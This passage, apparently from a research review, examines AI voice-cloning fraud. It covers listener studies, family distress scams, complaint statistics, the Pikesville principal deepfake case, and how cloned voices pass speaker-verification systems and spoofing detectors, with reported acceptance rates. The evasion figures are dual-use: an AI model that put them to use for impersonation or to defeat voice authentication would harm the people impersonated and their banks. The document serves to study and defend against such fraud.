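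The call that worked best used a cloned voice and a story about a sister in distress. Of those who heard it, 36.1% said they would or might comply, compared with 16.5% for the AI calls overall. Participants judged a prepared recording, so the voice was presumably not their own sister's, and people may behave differently on a real call. The researchers also used different software for the sister's voice, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the story. How persuasive people found the caller predicted their answers better than how human the voice sounded. That's partly to be expected, since people who would comply are likely to call the caller persuasive.

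In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) varied urgency directly by having human speakers and generic AI voices read four scam scripts, each in a calm and an urgent tone. They asked 22 Americans which clips were AI-generated, and only 37.5% of the answers were correct. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so 50% isn't the right benchmark, although the researchers describe the result as below chance. Listeners' sensitivity to the difference between human and AI voices (d′) was close to zero.

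"Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent AI clips but for only two of the four calm ones. Listeners often said that emotion made a voice sound human, which may explain the difference, but with only four clips of each kind it could easily be chance. Tu's experiment can't settle the question because all its messages began by announcing an urgent, final notice. Its threats and rewards worked about equally well.

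### Why someone who can hear a clone may not act on it

Wrongly doubting a caller has consequences on the phone that it doesn't have in a test. The trusting listener in the earlier table of invented scores caught 60% of clones but wrongly accused one genuine speaker in five, and nobody could use the phone like that. If the same listener hears just as well but accuses only one genuine caller in 100, they will catch about 11% of clones, and at one in 1,000, about 2%. A husband may therefore do well in the laboratory and still miss nearly every clone on the phone, even though his hearing is just as good.

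Testing people also alerts them to what to listen for. Wenger's team used two versions of their survey, and the one that mentioned fake speech made listeners more sceptical of most of the voices. A general warning well in advance doesn't seem to be enough. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, told 186 university participants that they would receive a scam call within three months. Live callers phoned them with invented stories and asked for personal information, and a large fraction were deceived. The researchers expected people to become less alert as the weeks passed. A warning during the call may work better. Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, tested spoken warnings with 36 blind and 36 sighted people and reported that users heeded them.

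A bad phone line can hide the small errors that reveal a cloned voice, and listeners can blame the line for any errors they still notice. One of Wenger's students blamed the strange voice on a cheap microphone, and two thought the speaker had a cold, apparently without prompting. None of these experiments compared good and bad lines, so the size of this effect is unknown. Such explanations may be especially convincing to people who know how much the caller's voice varies.

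Some people notice a problem but don't like to mention it. One student, when asked why they hadn't commented on the voice, told the researchers that it would have been "quite the insult". Several others said the presence of an obviously human interviewer had reassured them. On a family call, one confident relative listening in could have the same effect.

Fear is harder to study because researchers can hardly make a mother believe that someone has kidnapped her daughter. The threats in Tu's experiment concerned pay and taxes. The pairs in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* thought emergencies would make the scam work, and the sister story got the highest stated compliance in the survey of 4,100 people. Both results suggest that fear makes people more likely to comply, but neither shows how it affects the way they listen. A mother might notice something wrong with the voice and take it as a sign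 that her daughter is hurt.

### Calling back

In *Whose voice is it anyway?*, Carlon, Khan and colleagues (2026) advise people to hang up on a suspicious call and check it through another channel. Denise's husband, for example, could ring her on the number he has always used and ask whether she wants the money moved, and the quality of the clone would then make no difference.

The listener has to choose the number himself when he rings back to check a call. In Tu's experiment, 112 people rang back the number on their screen and heard the same scam recording again. If a fraudster has faked the display to show Denise's real number, ringing it should reach her. But if the call came from an unfamiliar number, with a story about a broken phone, ringing back will reach the fraudster. Faking a caller ID is trivial, according to Sharevski and colleagues, so seeing Denise's number on the screen doesn't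 confirm that she is calling.

The method can fail in other ways. Denise may be in a meeting and not pick up, which will seem to confirm that she is in trouble. The caller may forbid the husband to hang up, so he would need a second phone or someone else to call her. If he messages her instead, a fraudster who has taken over her account can reply.

People often call the person being impersonated only after sending money. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes a Californian mother who wired $5,400 to a supposed kidnapper after hearing a recording of her daughter's panicked voice. She called her daughter only when the daughter didn't appear at the agreed place, and found her at work. Calling before she sent the money would probably have exposed the deception.

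### Family codewords

The pairs in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no immediate defence against these calls except a codeword that scammers couldn't easily guess. The security company Trend Micro also recommends a codeword in *AI Voice Cloning* (2026), and says that families should agree on it aloud. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, a staff member describes using an old pet name with his wife. He and his brother use an app that generates changing codes, and either can ask the other for the first three digits.

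So far, the case for codewords rests on advice and opinion. None of the experiments described here measured whether relatives remember a codeword months later, ask for it when frightened, or refuse to help when the caller can't give it. A codeword helps only if somebody asks for it, and in Wenger's interviews the students who doubted the voice didn't challenge the speaker. If a family agrees to ask whenever a call involves money, the question no longer implies an accusation, so it may be easier to ask.

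A caller who is asked for the family's code word can have an excuse ready. A supposed kidnapper may refuse to let the daughter speak again, and a fake relative may cry and say she can't think. The listener may give the word away by asking "Is it the dog's name?", or may have chosen a name that anyone can find on social media. A real daughter who has just been in a car accident may also forget the word, and her parents may then refuse to help her.

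Codes that change are harder to guess, and an old one is useless to anyone who overhears it. But the brother needs his own phone to read the code, so he can't prove who he is if he has lost that phone and is calling from a stranger's. No code works with a recorded message like the one in Denise's voice, because a recording can't answer a question.

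## What victims, complaints and surveys show

Outside experiments, most evidence about clones comes from people who believe a clone deceived or imitated them. The deceived and the imitated are usually different people with different complaints. If a clone of Denise persuades her husband to move the money, he can report a fraud. Denise has lost no money, but she may have to convince her employer that she never took the trip fund. Official figures mostly cover people who were deceived, like her husband.

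### Complaints about relatives in trouble

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints of online crime in 2025, with claimed losses of nearly $21 billion. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses from "distress scams", in which a caller poses as a relative or close friend in an emergency, at over $5 million, or about one dollar in every 4,000 reported lost. The figure appears in a section on AI, which describes these callers as using cloned voices, but the FBI doesn't specify whether it covers all distress scams or only those with suspected clones.

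In 2025 the FBI also began labelling complaints as "AI related". The table lists the types of crime in which a fraudster might imitate a particular person.

| Type of complaint | All complaints | AI-related complaints | Losses in AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | $19.0 million |
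| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | $1.4 million |
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

Distress scams fall under confidence and romance fraud, so they make up an unknown share of those 626 complaints. The FBI's breakdown by type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, and the rest may include a few more distress scams. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster often poses as a boss or a supplier, is rarer but much more expensive, at about $224,000 per AI-related complaint. Denise's colleague would have to watch for this kind of fraud. The FBI mentions both cloned voices and computer-written emails as methods but doesn't count them separately.

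The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, keeps a separate database. People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposters of every kind in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020 (FTC, 2026). Imposters often pose as banks or other businesses, and those who did took nearly $1 billion. They seem to pose as relatives less often. An earlier FTC report (2025) covers Americans aged 60 and over who lost money in 2024 to a fraud that began with a phone call. The fraudsters most often posed as a business (40% of reports), then as a government body (23%), and prize and lottery scams came third (15%). Family impersonation was not in the top three, but *Top Scams of 2025* (2026), from the consumer site Fraud.org, lists it among the ten most frequent complaints.

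McVean writes in her CREST article that fraudsters using cloned voices have stolen millions of pounds in recent years, but she doesn't say in which countries. She cites three news reports and a blog post by the security software company McAfee. Two of the news reports are about criminals who imitated company bosses' voices, so the figure doesn't measure what families lose.

### How many people complain

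All these figures leave out people who never complain. The FTC calls the losses in its database the "tip of the iceberg" and cites surveys in which 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. Another study used customer records from nine FTC court cases and found that about 2% of defrauded customers had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

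The FTC uses rates like these to estimate that fraud cost older Americans between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, although they reported losing only about $2.4 billion. If people under-report distress scams to the same degree, the FBI's $5 million would imply actual losses of roughly $20 million to $170 million. But the reporting rates come from other kinds of fraud, and victims may report distress scams more or less often. A grandfather who paid bail for a grandson who was never in jail may be too embarrassed to tell anyone, or he may call the police within the hour.

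### How a complaint becomes "AI related"

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it contains a reference to artificial intelligence. Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the label doesn't require anyone to have examined a recording. The count can therefore include victims who wrongly assumed the caller used AI and miss victims who were deceived by a cloned voice but didn't know to mention AI.

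The label also covers frauds that involved no impersonation. Someone who put money into a bogus fund that promised profits from "AI trading" would mention AI in the complaint. The FBI lists several ways investment fraudsters use the technology, including fake videos of celebrities and chatbots that hold thousands of conversations at once. The $632 million in the table combines all of these.

The FBI notes that total losses to investment fraud exceeded $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap between the two sums doesn't show it, because much of the $8 billion may have gone to fraudsters who used no AI.

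Because the label is new, there are no earlier figures for comparison. Future comparisons will also be hard to interpret, because the count could rise without any increase in cloning. A fraud victim in 2017 might have written "I was certain it was him", while a victim of the same fraud today might write "they cloned his voice", having heard about voice cloning in the news.

The FTC's report on older adults sorts complaints by the type of fraud, how the fraudster made contact and how the victim paid, so its figures don't show how many callers used a cloned voice. Some complaints are also secondhand. Of the reports made directly to the FTC about victims aged 80 and over, someone other than the victim filed about 16%, presumably often a son or daughter. A daughter may write that the voice was identical to her own even though she did not hear the call. The reports filed by others also describe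 larger losses, with a median of $6,000.

### "It sounded just like her"

Scammers posed as grandchildren in trouble long before anyone could clone a voice. The FBI's definition of confidence fraud includes the "Grandparent's Scheme" without reference to technology. The scam needs only a sobbing voice, a bad line and a listener who supplies the name by asking "Katie, is that you?" In the survey of 4,100 Americans described earlier, more than a third of those who heard a distressed "sister" said they would or might comply, though the voice was presumably not their sister's.

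A victim's certainty about the voice is weaker evidence of a clone than it seems. In an invented example, 1,000 people lose money to callers posing as relatives, and 200 of those callers used a clone. If 90% of the people deceived by a clone later say it sounded just like the relative, that makes 180 people. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the other 800, who were deceived without a clone, say the same thing.

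| Share of victims of uncloned voices who say "it sounded just like her" | Number who say it | Chance that a victim who says it heard a clone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 400 | 31% |
| 80% | 640 | 22% |

In the last row, the statement hardly changes the starting figure of 20%. The share in the first column is the one that matters, but complaints can't provide it because nobody knows which complainants heard a clone.

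An expert could compare a recording with genuine speech or look for traces of synthesis, but most phone calls are not recorded. Denise's husband would be better placed than most victims, because the voice message stays on his phone. Police might also find the fraudster's computer, with the cloned voice and the clips used to make it.

Errors in the other direction are just as hard to count. A mother who has paid a ransom normally speaks to her daughter within hours and learns that the call was a fraud, but not how the caller did it. When a clone damages someone's reputation and everybody believes it, there may be no complaint about a clone. For example, if a cloned voice makes a secretary appear to admit stealing trip money, the records will show only the admission.

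Complaints also cannot show whether knowing a voice protects people. The victims of fake-grandson calls are grandparents, so the complaints all come from people who know the real voice. To find out whether that knowledge helped, researchers would also need to know how many grandparents heard a clone and hung up. About 74% of the fraud reports the FTC receives from older adults involve no loss, but someone who hangs up on an obvious fake has little reason to report it.

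### Interviews about family calls

Interviews can draw out details that a complaint form leaves out, but they still don't prove that a voice was artificial. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) interviewed blind and partially sighted people about proving their identity to government services. One woman said older people she knew had received fake family-emergency calls in AI-generated voices. Her secondhand account was the only evidence the researchers had that the voices were artificial.

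Another participant told the researchers about an attack on her boyfriend. The fraudsters used personal details from data breaches, combined phone calls with text messages and pressed him to send money through Apple Pay. The researchers present this under the heading of AI impersonation, but the attack as described didn't require a cloned voice, because stolen personal details can be enough to make a stranger convincing.

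A sighted person who doubts a voice can ask for a video call, but that does little for someone who can't see the screen. One participant said of AI impersonation that "you can't really tell the difference" and feared that voice, the channel blind people depend on most, had become the easiest to attack.

*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports how older people expect to respond to such a call. Some had lost money to scams and feared it would happen again. Younger relatives had advised many of them to avoid live conversations with unknown callers. This advice would protect them from someone impersonating a grandson from an unfamiliar number, but not if the call appeared under the real grandson's name. Many participants already checked suspicious messages by contacting a relative directly, and some pointed out that this fails if the relative doesn't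 answer.

These are plans, and people may not follow them during a frightening call. Neither set of interviews was designed to study people deceived by a confirmed clone, so they give a better picture of how families worry about cloning than of how often it happens to them.

### The principal of Pikesville High School

One case avoids most of these problems, because the clip survived, experts examined it and police investigated who had sent it. It also concerns a private individual whom many listeners knew. In January 2024, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of a high school near Baltimore, appeared to insult Black students and the local Jewish community. It sounded like a secretly taped conversation.

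A month earlier, Eiswert had begun investigating the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. According to charging documents quoted by The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, Darien had approved a payment of $1,916 to his roommate, a basketball coach, on the pretence that the man coached girls' football. Police believed Darien made the recording in retaliation.

Three teachers, including Darien, received the clip by email the night before it went viral. Another of them told police that she had forwarded it to a student she knew would spread it quickly. She also sent it to the media and to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. An Instagram account with hundreds of thousands of followers then posted it. Within hours, one version was on its way to two million views, about 60 times the population of Pikesville, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*.

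The school system put Eiswert on paid leave and brought in two other people to run the school. Strangers sent him threats, and police guarded his home. Callers overwhelmed the school's front desk, so parents had trouble getting through about ordinary matters.

### Who believed the recording

The listeners knew Eiswert in very different ways, and whether they believed the clip did not consistently depend on whether they knew him.

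| Listener | Knowledge of Eiswert | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Alfie Malone, a postman and podcaster in Baltimore | None, apart from recordings online | Believed the clip and shared it |
| Students at the school | Knew him as their principal | Told The Banner that they believed it |
| Former students | Had known him at school | Declared on social media that it was him |
| Teachers at the school | Worked for him | Feared that someone had hidden recording devices in the building |
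| Former colleagues | Had worked with him | Said he would never say such things |
| The vice-principal whom the speaker seems to address | Worked with him, and would have been in the conversation | Told police that it never took place |

Malone checked the clip as a careful stranger might, by comparing it with genuine recordings of Eiswert on social media. They sounded the same to him, so he passed the clip on. His mistake is unsurprising, because Barrington and colleagues' listeners usually accepted such pairs as the same voice too. Malone also told the BBC that the clip felt true because it matched the racism he had experienced at school and at work.

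The former colleagues doubted the clip, but they told The Banner they did so because of Eiswert's character, and they did not claim to have heard anything wrong with the voice. The students also knew his voice, yet they believed the clip. They may have heard less of his voice, or been readier to believe the worst of a principal. News reports are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the people who spoke to reporters were not a random sample of those who knew him.

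The vice-principal knew whether the conversation in the recording had happened, so she did not need to judge the sound or the purported speaker's character. Baltimore Fishbowl reports that the speaker addresses someone called Kathy, whom listeners took to be the vice-principal.

The clip was not very good. Experts remarked on its flat tone, unusually clean background and lack of regular breathing, and close listeners could hear the edits between sentences. But it used school jargon and the names of real staff, so it seemed that only an insider could have recorded it. If the police were right, an insider had made it, and his knowledge of the school made up for the weaknesses of the voice.

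### Proving that it was false

Eiswert denied making the remarks from the beginning. His union representative immediately told a reporter that they suspected AI, and The Banner published this. Many readers took it for an excuse, and it added to the anger against him. According to The Banner, the head of the union was the only official who suggested that the recording was artificial. The superintendent of schools had called the comments "disturbing".

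In March 2024, two specialists examined the clip for The Banner. One was Siwei Lyu, who co-wrote the survey of AI-generated voices mentioned earlier, and the other ran a company that sells detection software. Both concluded that the clip was almost certainly AI-generated, though neither claimed to be completely sure. Police then consulted two professors. CBS News reports that one, whom the FBI had contracted, found traces of AI-generated material and background noise that a person had added afterwards. The other, Hany Farid, who worked with Barrington, found that somebody had spliced several recordings together.

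Investigators needed other evidence to identify the sender. They connected Darien to the email account that had first distributed the clip, and found that he had used the school's network to search for AI tools. In April 2024, about three months after the clip appeared, the police chief announced that there was conclusive evidence that it was not authentic. Officers arrested Darien at an airport.

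Few private people can expect as much help as Eiswert had. A local newspaper paid attention, a union spoke up, and several experts and a police force worked on one clip. A person whose clone circulates only among 40 neighbours might get none of this. The BBC notes that social media companies have policies on removing or labelling AI-generated posts but act only once someone can prove a clip is fake. In Eiswert's case, proving it took three months, and the clip had reached most of its audience on the first day.

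### What the courts did

While the case was still unsolved, a criminal justice specialist at the American Bar Association told The Banner that she couldn't think of a charge that would fit. The maker of the clip hadn't stolen anything or hacked a computer. Prosecutors eventually charged Darien with disrupting school activities, which carries a maximum sentence of six months, and with theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness.

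In April 2025, Darien accepted a plea deal on the disruption charge alone, and the judge sentenced him to four months in jail, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. He entered an Alford plea, accepting that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but not admitting guilt, so no jury weighed the evidence about how he had made the recording. He is now serving a 20-year sentence that a federal judge gave him in November 2026 for sexually exploiting boys, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

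Eiswert sued Darien and the school system, which he accused of refusing to correct the record after an employee faked his voice. The Banner reports that the parties settled and that the court records don't give the terms. He now runs a middle school elsewhere in the county. After the plea hearing, he said he was beginning to heal but that "this experience will never leave me", according to *‘Life will never be the same’*, an account reposted on the website of the police union FOP Lodge 4.

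### When people know that it is fake

Most of the harm to Eiswert came from people believing the clip. The school system would hardly have suspended him over a recording it knew was fake, and the threats came from people who thought he had insulted them. He would have suffered less if more listeners had detected the clone or trusted his former colleagues.

The recording sometimes continued to affect people after they learned it was fake. Months after the arrest, a woman who lived opposite the school talked to a BBC reporter for several minutes as though the recording were real. When her husband reminded her that it was fake, she said she had found that out but was still angry. The reporter had previously met other people who accepted that a clip was fake but still thought it showed what the speaker's group really believed. Others never heard the correction, including a friend of Malone's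 who still didn't know the clip was artificial on the day Malone was interviewed.

With sexual images, the harm may not depend on anyone ever believing the image is real. Suppose somebody puts Denise's face on a naked body and sends the picture to parents at the school where she works, with the words "AI, obviously". Nobody is deceived, but she still has to face them at work. A threat to publish such a picture can also be effective, because she may pay to stop people from seeing it whether or not they would believe it.

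Personal familiarity gives little protection against fake intimate images. A husband can tell everyone that the body isn't his wife's, but the picture will still have humiliated her. The people who know her are also the audience she minds about most. Strangers in another country would see only an anonymous woman. The image is effective because people who know her can recognise her, whether or not they can also tell that it is fake.

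Complaint data are a poor measure of this harm, partly because agencies measure harm in money. In 2025 the FBI counted 214 AI-related complaints about the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, with total reported losses of $9,866, or about $46 each. It also received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, which means threatening to publish sexual pictures of someone unless they pay or send more. The FBI says most offenders first get genuine pictures from the victim, though some only claim to have one. Its figures don't separate genuine pictures from synthetic ones. The FBI also says shame and fear often keep victims from asking for help.

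A survey could reach people who never complain, but its result would depend heavily on the wording. "Has anyone made a fake sexual image of you?" includes pictures the maker kept to himself, whereas "Has anyone shared one?" does not. Both questions miss people who don't know a picture exists, such as a woman whose classmates pass a fake around a private chat.

### Private people and public figures

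None of these complaint figures or interviews compares clones of private individuals with clones of famous people. The FBI sorts its AI-related complaints by type of crime, so the same category can include both.

Lyu told The Banner he thinks that fakes of celebrities and politicians are easier to detect because so many genuine recordings of them exist, and that fakes of less prominent people do more damage. The first claim fits the familiarity explanation, but the Pikesville case only partly supports it. Genuine recordings of Eiswert were available, including a three-minute video that had been online since 2018, and when Malone compared the clip with some of them, he became more confident that it was real.

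Investment fraud is a further reason for doubt. The FBI describes fraudsters who use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and well-known executives to promote worthless schemes. Some viewers hand over their savings even though they may have seen and heard the real person for years. It is unclear how many do so, because the $632 million also includes frauds that involved only a chatbot or the word "AI". More people may well doubt a clone of a film star than a clone of a school principal, but the fraudster needs only a few people in a very large audience to believe it.

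## How speaker verification responds to cloned voices

In the invented case, the sender also played the clip over the phone to Denise's bank. Unlike most readers of the town page, the bank has a genuine sample of her voice to compare the clip with. Its speaker verification software is also much better than human strangers at matching voices, but that does not protect her account from a clone.

### From a recording to a decision

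Verification begins with enrolment, when Denise speaks briefly and the bank's software stores a description of her voice. Wenger and colleagues distinguish text-dependent systems, in which a customer says the same phrase at enrolment and at every login, from text-independent systems, which accept any words.

The stored description is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from a recording. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which developers train a network to tell apart the speakers in a large collection of recordings. The network measures many short stretches of sound, combines the measurements over the whole recording and condenses them into a list of fixed length. Developers can then use the network on people outside the collection, such as Denise. The six models in Tang and Groh's benchmark that were trained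 this way produce between 192 and 512 numbers per recording. If a customer supplies several recordings, the software can average their embeddings, as the system in *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) does.

When somebody rings and claims to be Denise, the software turns the new recording into an embedding as well. It then calculates how closely the new list, b, points in the same direction as the stored one, a. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

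c = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

Multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adding up the results, gives a · b. The length of a list, ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The bank chooses a threshold in advance, and the software accepts any caller who scores above it.

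Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and Denise's stored embedding were (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4), or 3. The three callers below also have embeddings of length 3, so each sum is divided by 3 × 3, or 9.

| Caller | Embedding | a · b | Similarity | Decision at a threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise, with a cold | (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 0.89 | Accept |
| A stranger | (2, −2, 1) | 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.44 | Reject |
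| A clone of Denise | (2, 2, 1) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 0.89 | Accept |

The clone's embedding and Denise's differ, but they are equally close to the stored one. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.90, it rejects Denise as well as the clone.

### Why a good clone passes

The score measures whose voice a recording resembles, and anyone cloning Denise's voice wants the clone to resemble hers. The cloning process that Sun and colleagues describe also starts from a numerical description of the target's voice, and the bank's software calculates much the same kind of description from the cloned recording.

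A low equal error rate on genuine speakers is therefore weak evidence of how well a verifier rejects clones. For this reason, the evaluation plan *SASV Challenge 2022* (2022) defines three equal error rates: one with other real people as the impostors, one with spoofed speech (synthetic or converted speech meant to pass for the customer), and one with both. *SASV 2022* (2022) reports the results. A standard verifier had an equal error rate of 1.63% against real people and 23.83% against the mixture. Its rate for spoofed speech alone must have been higher than 23.83%, because the mixture included the real people it handled well.

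Results with newer clones are similar. The best four of Tang and Groh's models had equal error rates between 1.5% and 1.9% when comparing genuine recordings from different interviews and podcasts. Human listeners did far worse on the same pairs.

Tang and Groh also pooled the genuine and cloned pairs and counted each clone as the person it copied. The same four models had equal error rates between 2.7% and 3.6% on this set, in which 400 of the 900 same-speaker pairs included a clone. Even if every wrongly rejected pair had included a clone, each model would still have accepted at least about 92% of the clones, compared with 59% for human listeners.

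Speaker verification software is better than strangers at matching a person's voice across changes of mood or microphone, and it also matches cloned voices to the real speaker despite the changes that cloning makes. These figures come from publicly available models that had no protection against synthetic speech, tested on clones of celebrities, nearly all made with one commercial product. A bank's system may use a stricter threshold, and a phone line may change the scores.

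### Four systems in 2021

Wenger and colleagues tested cloned voices on the open-source verifier Resemblyzer and on three products: Microsoft's Azure speaker recognition service, the voice login of the messaging and payment app WeChat, and Amazon's Alexa. For Resemblyzer and Azure, they cloned speakers from public speech collections. For WeChat and Alexa, 14 volunteers tried clones of their own voices on their own accounts.

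| System | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblyzer | Cloned clips accepted, in two speech collections | 50.5% and 100% |
| Azure | Cloned clips accepted, in the same two collections | 29.5% and 21.5% |
| WeChat | Volunteers whose account a clone opened | 9 of 14 |
| Alexa | Cloned commands that worked like genuine ones | 62% |

The table gives results for the more successful of two cloning systems. Clips from the other system rarely passed, and in one collection neither verifier accepted any.

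A low acceptance rate per clip can still be dangerous if a caller is allowed to keep trying. Azure rejected most cloned clips, but it accepted at least one of ten clips for 62.5% of the speakers. WeChat allowed six voice attempts a day before it required a password, and on average 1.33 of each volunteer's six cloned clips worked. If every clip had independently had the same chance of working, about 78% of the volunteers would have had at least one success. The actual figure was 64% because the successes were unevenly spread, with all six clips working for one volunteer and none for five others.

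Azure also accepted clones of women more often than clones of men, at 47% versus 8% in one collection and 29% versus 14% in the other. But Barrington and colleagues' listeners were less likely to answer "same" for women. So the people whose clones best deceive software may not be those whose clones best deceive listeners, although the two experiments used different cloning systems.

The Alexa result is the hardest to interpret. In a few further tests, a real person could sometimes reach data that someone else's voice profile was supposed to protect. Some of the cloned commands may therefore have worked because Alexa's check was loose, regardless of how good the clone was.

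An older kind of synthesiser did much worse. It had fooled verifiers of its own generation more than 90% of the time, but Azure accepted at most 11% of its clips and Resemblyzer accepted none. Verifiers had thus improved enough to reject most clones of one generation before the next arrived. The 2021 clones themselves sounded crude.

The researchers listed JP Morgan Chase and HSBC among companies using voice checks on their phone lines, and noted that a human impersonator had already defeated HSBC's. They did not test either bank's system. They reported their results to Microsoft, WeChat and Amazon, so these figures don't show how the products behave now.

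### Adding a spoofing detector

The obvious remedy is to make callers pass two checks, whether the voice is Denise's and whether the speech is genuine. Researchers call this spoofing-aware speaker verification. Some systems run the checks one after the other, and others merge the two scores or train one network to do both.

Suppose a verifier accepts 97% of Denise's own calls and 95% of clones, and a detector passes 97% of genuine calls and 5% of clones. If the bank requires calls to pass both, and their errors are independent, it accepts about 94% of her calls and just under 5% of the clones. The detector provides nearly all the protection against clones, but adding it roughly doubles the share of Denise's own calls that the bank rejects, from 3% to about 6%.

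Public competitions measure how much a detector can add to speaker verification. The largest recent one is ASVspoof 5 (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024). Earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in a studio. The fifth used almost 2,000 people who had recorded themselves with their own equipment, which is closer to the recordings a private individual leaves behind. The organisers also had contributors test their clones against verifiers and detectors in advance, so entrants faced fakes that were unusually hard to detect.

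The organisers scored the combined systems by a cost instead of an error rate:

cost = 1.58 × (share of genuine customers rejected) + 0.16 × (share of strangers accepted) + 0.84 × (share of clones accepted).

A system that accepts everyone has a cost of 1. The weights assume that one attempt in 20 is a clone and that accepting an impostor is ten times as bad as rejecting a customer.

| Competition | Measure (lower is better) | Verifier alone | Organisers' spoofing-aware systems | Best entry |
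|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASV 2022 | Equal error rate, with strangers and clones as impostors | 23.83% | 1.71% and 6.54% | 0.13% |
| ASVspoof 5, restricted training data | Cost | 0.69 | 0.57 and 0.68 | 0.28 |
| ASVspoof 5, outside training data allowed | Cost | 0.69 | none | 0.08 |

In ASVspoof 5, the organisers' verifier had an equal error rate of about 5% without clones, meaning that at one threshold it rejected about 5% of genuine customers and accepted about 5% of strangers. Those errors add only about 0.09 to its detection cost, which was at least 0.69 at every threshold. If the error rate and the detection cost were measured on the same recordings, the verifier must have accepted roughly 70% or more of the clones at that threshold. The best entry had a detection cost of 0.0756, so it rejected at most 4.8% of genuine customers and accepted at most 9% of clones.

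Some teams also reported a tandem equal error rate, the point at which a system makes all three kinds of mistake equally often. The lowest was 4.3%, compared with 28.8% for one of the organisers' own systems. (The team with the lowest cost did not submit the separate scores that this measure needs.)

Adding a detector can also make almost no difference. The same system combined a verifier with a detector that had done well in earlier competitions, but its detection cost was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the verifier alone. Two years earlier, a similar combination had cut the error rate from 23.83% to 1.71%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the detector failed because the recordings were more varied and the fakes more advanced. A good detector that a bank added in 2022 may have provided little protection by 2024 unless the bank kept it up to date.

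The best systems in the open condition used large speech models already trained on huge amounts of ordinary speech. But their results assume a threshold that the organisers chose afterwards, knowing which recordings were fake, whereas a bank has to choose one beforehand. In the part of the competition that tested detectors alone, the best entry had an equal error rate of 2.6%, yet at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance it would have accepted every fake, because its scores were on a different scale. Entrants did not have to use that scale, and rescaling scores is fairly easy. Still, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also called *ASVspoof 5*, argue that equal error rates do not reveal this problem or account for the different consequences of the two kinds of error. They also found that detection got worse when attackers had altered recordings to mislead the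 software, or when neural networks had compressed the audio.

Results from 2026 show the same dependence on familiar material. In the WildSpoof Challenge, which uses speech from outside the studio, some teams build speech generators and others build systems to resist spoofed speech (Wu, Jung and colleagues, *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan*, 2025). A Zurich team describes its entry in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The whole system had an equal error rate of 2.08%, and its detector had a rate of 0.16% on the kind of data it was trained on. But the team reports that detecting fakes in unfamiliar collections, such as ASVspoof 5, remained a critical problem.

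*Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models that can listen to audio. The models performed near chance when simply asked to do the task, but became competitive with conventional systems after training for it.

All of these are research systems, so their results don't show which banks have added a detector since 2021 or how well those detectors work. A bank also faces far fewer clones than the competitions assume. If one call in 1,000 is a clone and the system wrongly rejects 2% of genuine callers, it turns away about 20 customers for every cloned call. Those customers need another way to prove who they are, such as a password or a call back to their registered number. The bank could require the same proof from anyone who wants to move money, whatever their voice score, so that a clone alone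 would not be enough.

### Similarity scores and human ears

Tang and Groh propose a different kind of protection. Some clones score as the customer but sound like somebody else to people, and a model that predicted human judgements could flag them. To see how close existing models come to this, the researchers compared each model's similarity scores with the share of listeners who had answered "same" for each pair.

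Listeners disagree with one another, so no model could predict their answers perfectly. By comparing random halves of the listeners, the researchers estimated that a model could explain at most 70.5% of the variation between pairs. Resemblyzer, the best of the eleven models they tested, explained 43%, which is 61% of that maximum. It agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, and 72% of individual listeners agreed with the majority less often than it did.

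Resemblyzer was also the least accurate of the six purpose-built speaker models at identifying the real speaker, with an equal error rate of 12% on genuine pairs. The four most accurate models were slightly worse than Resemblyzer at predicting listeners' answers. Developers who train a model only to identify speakers can't assume that its output will match how people perceive voices.

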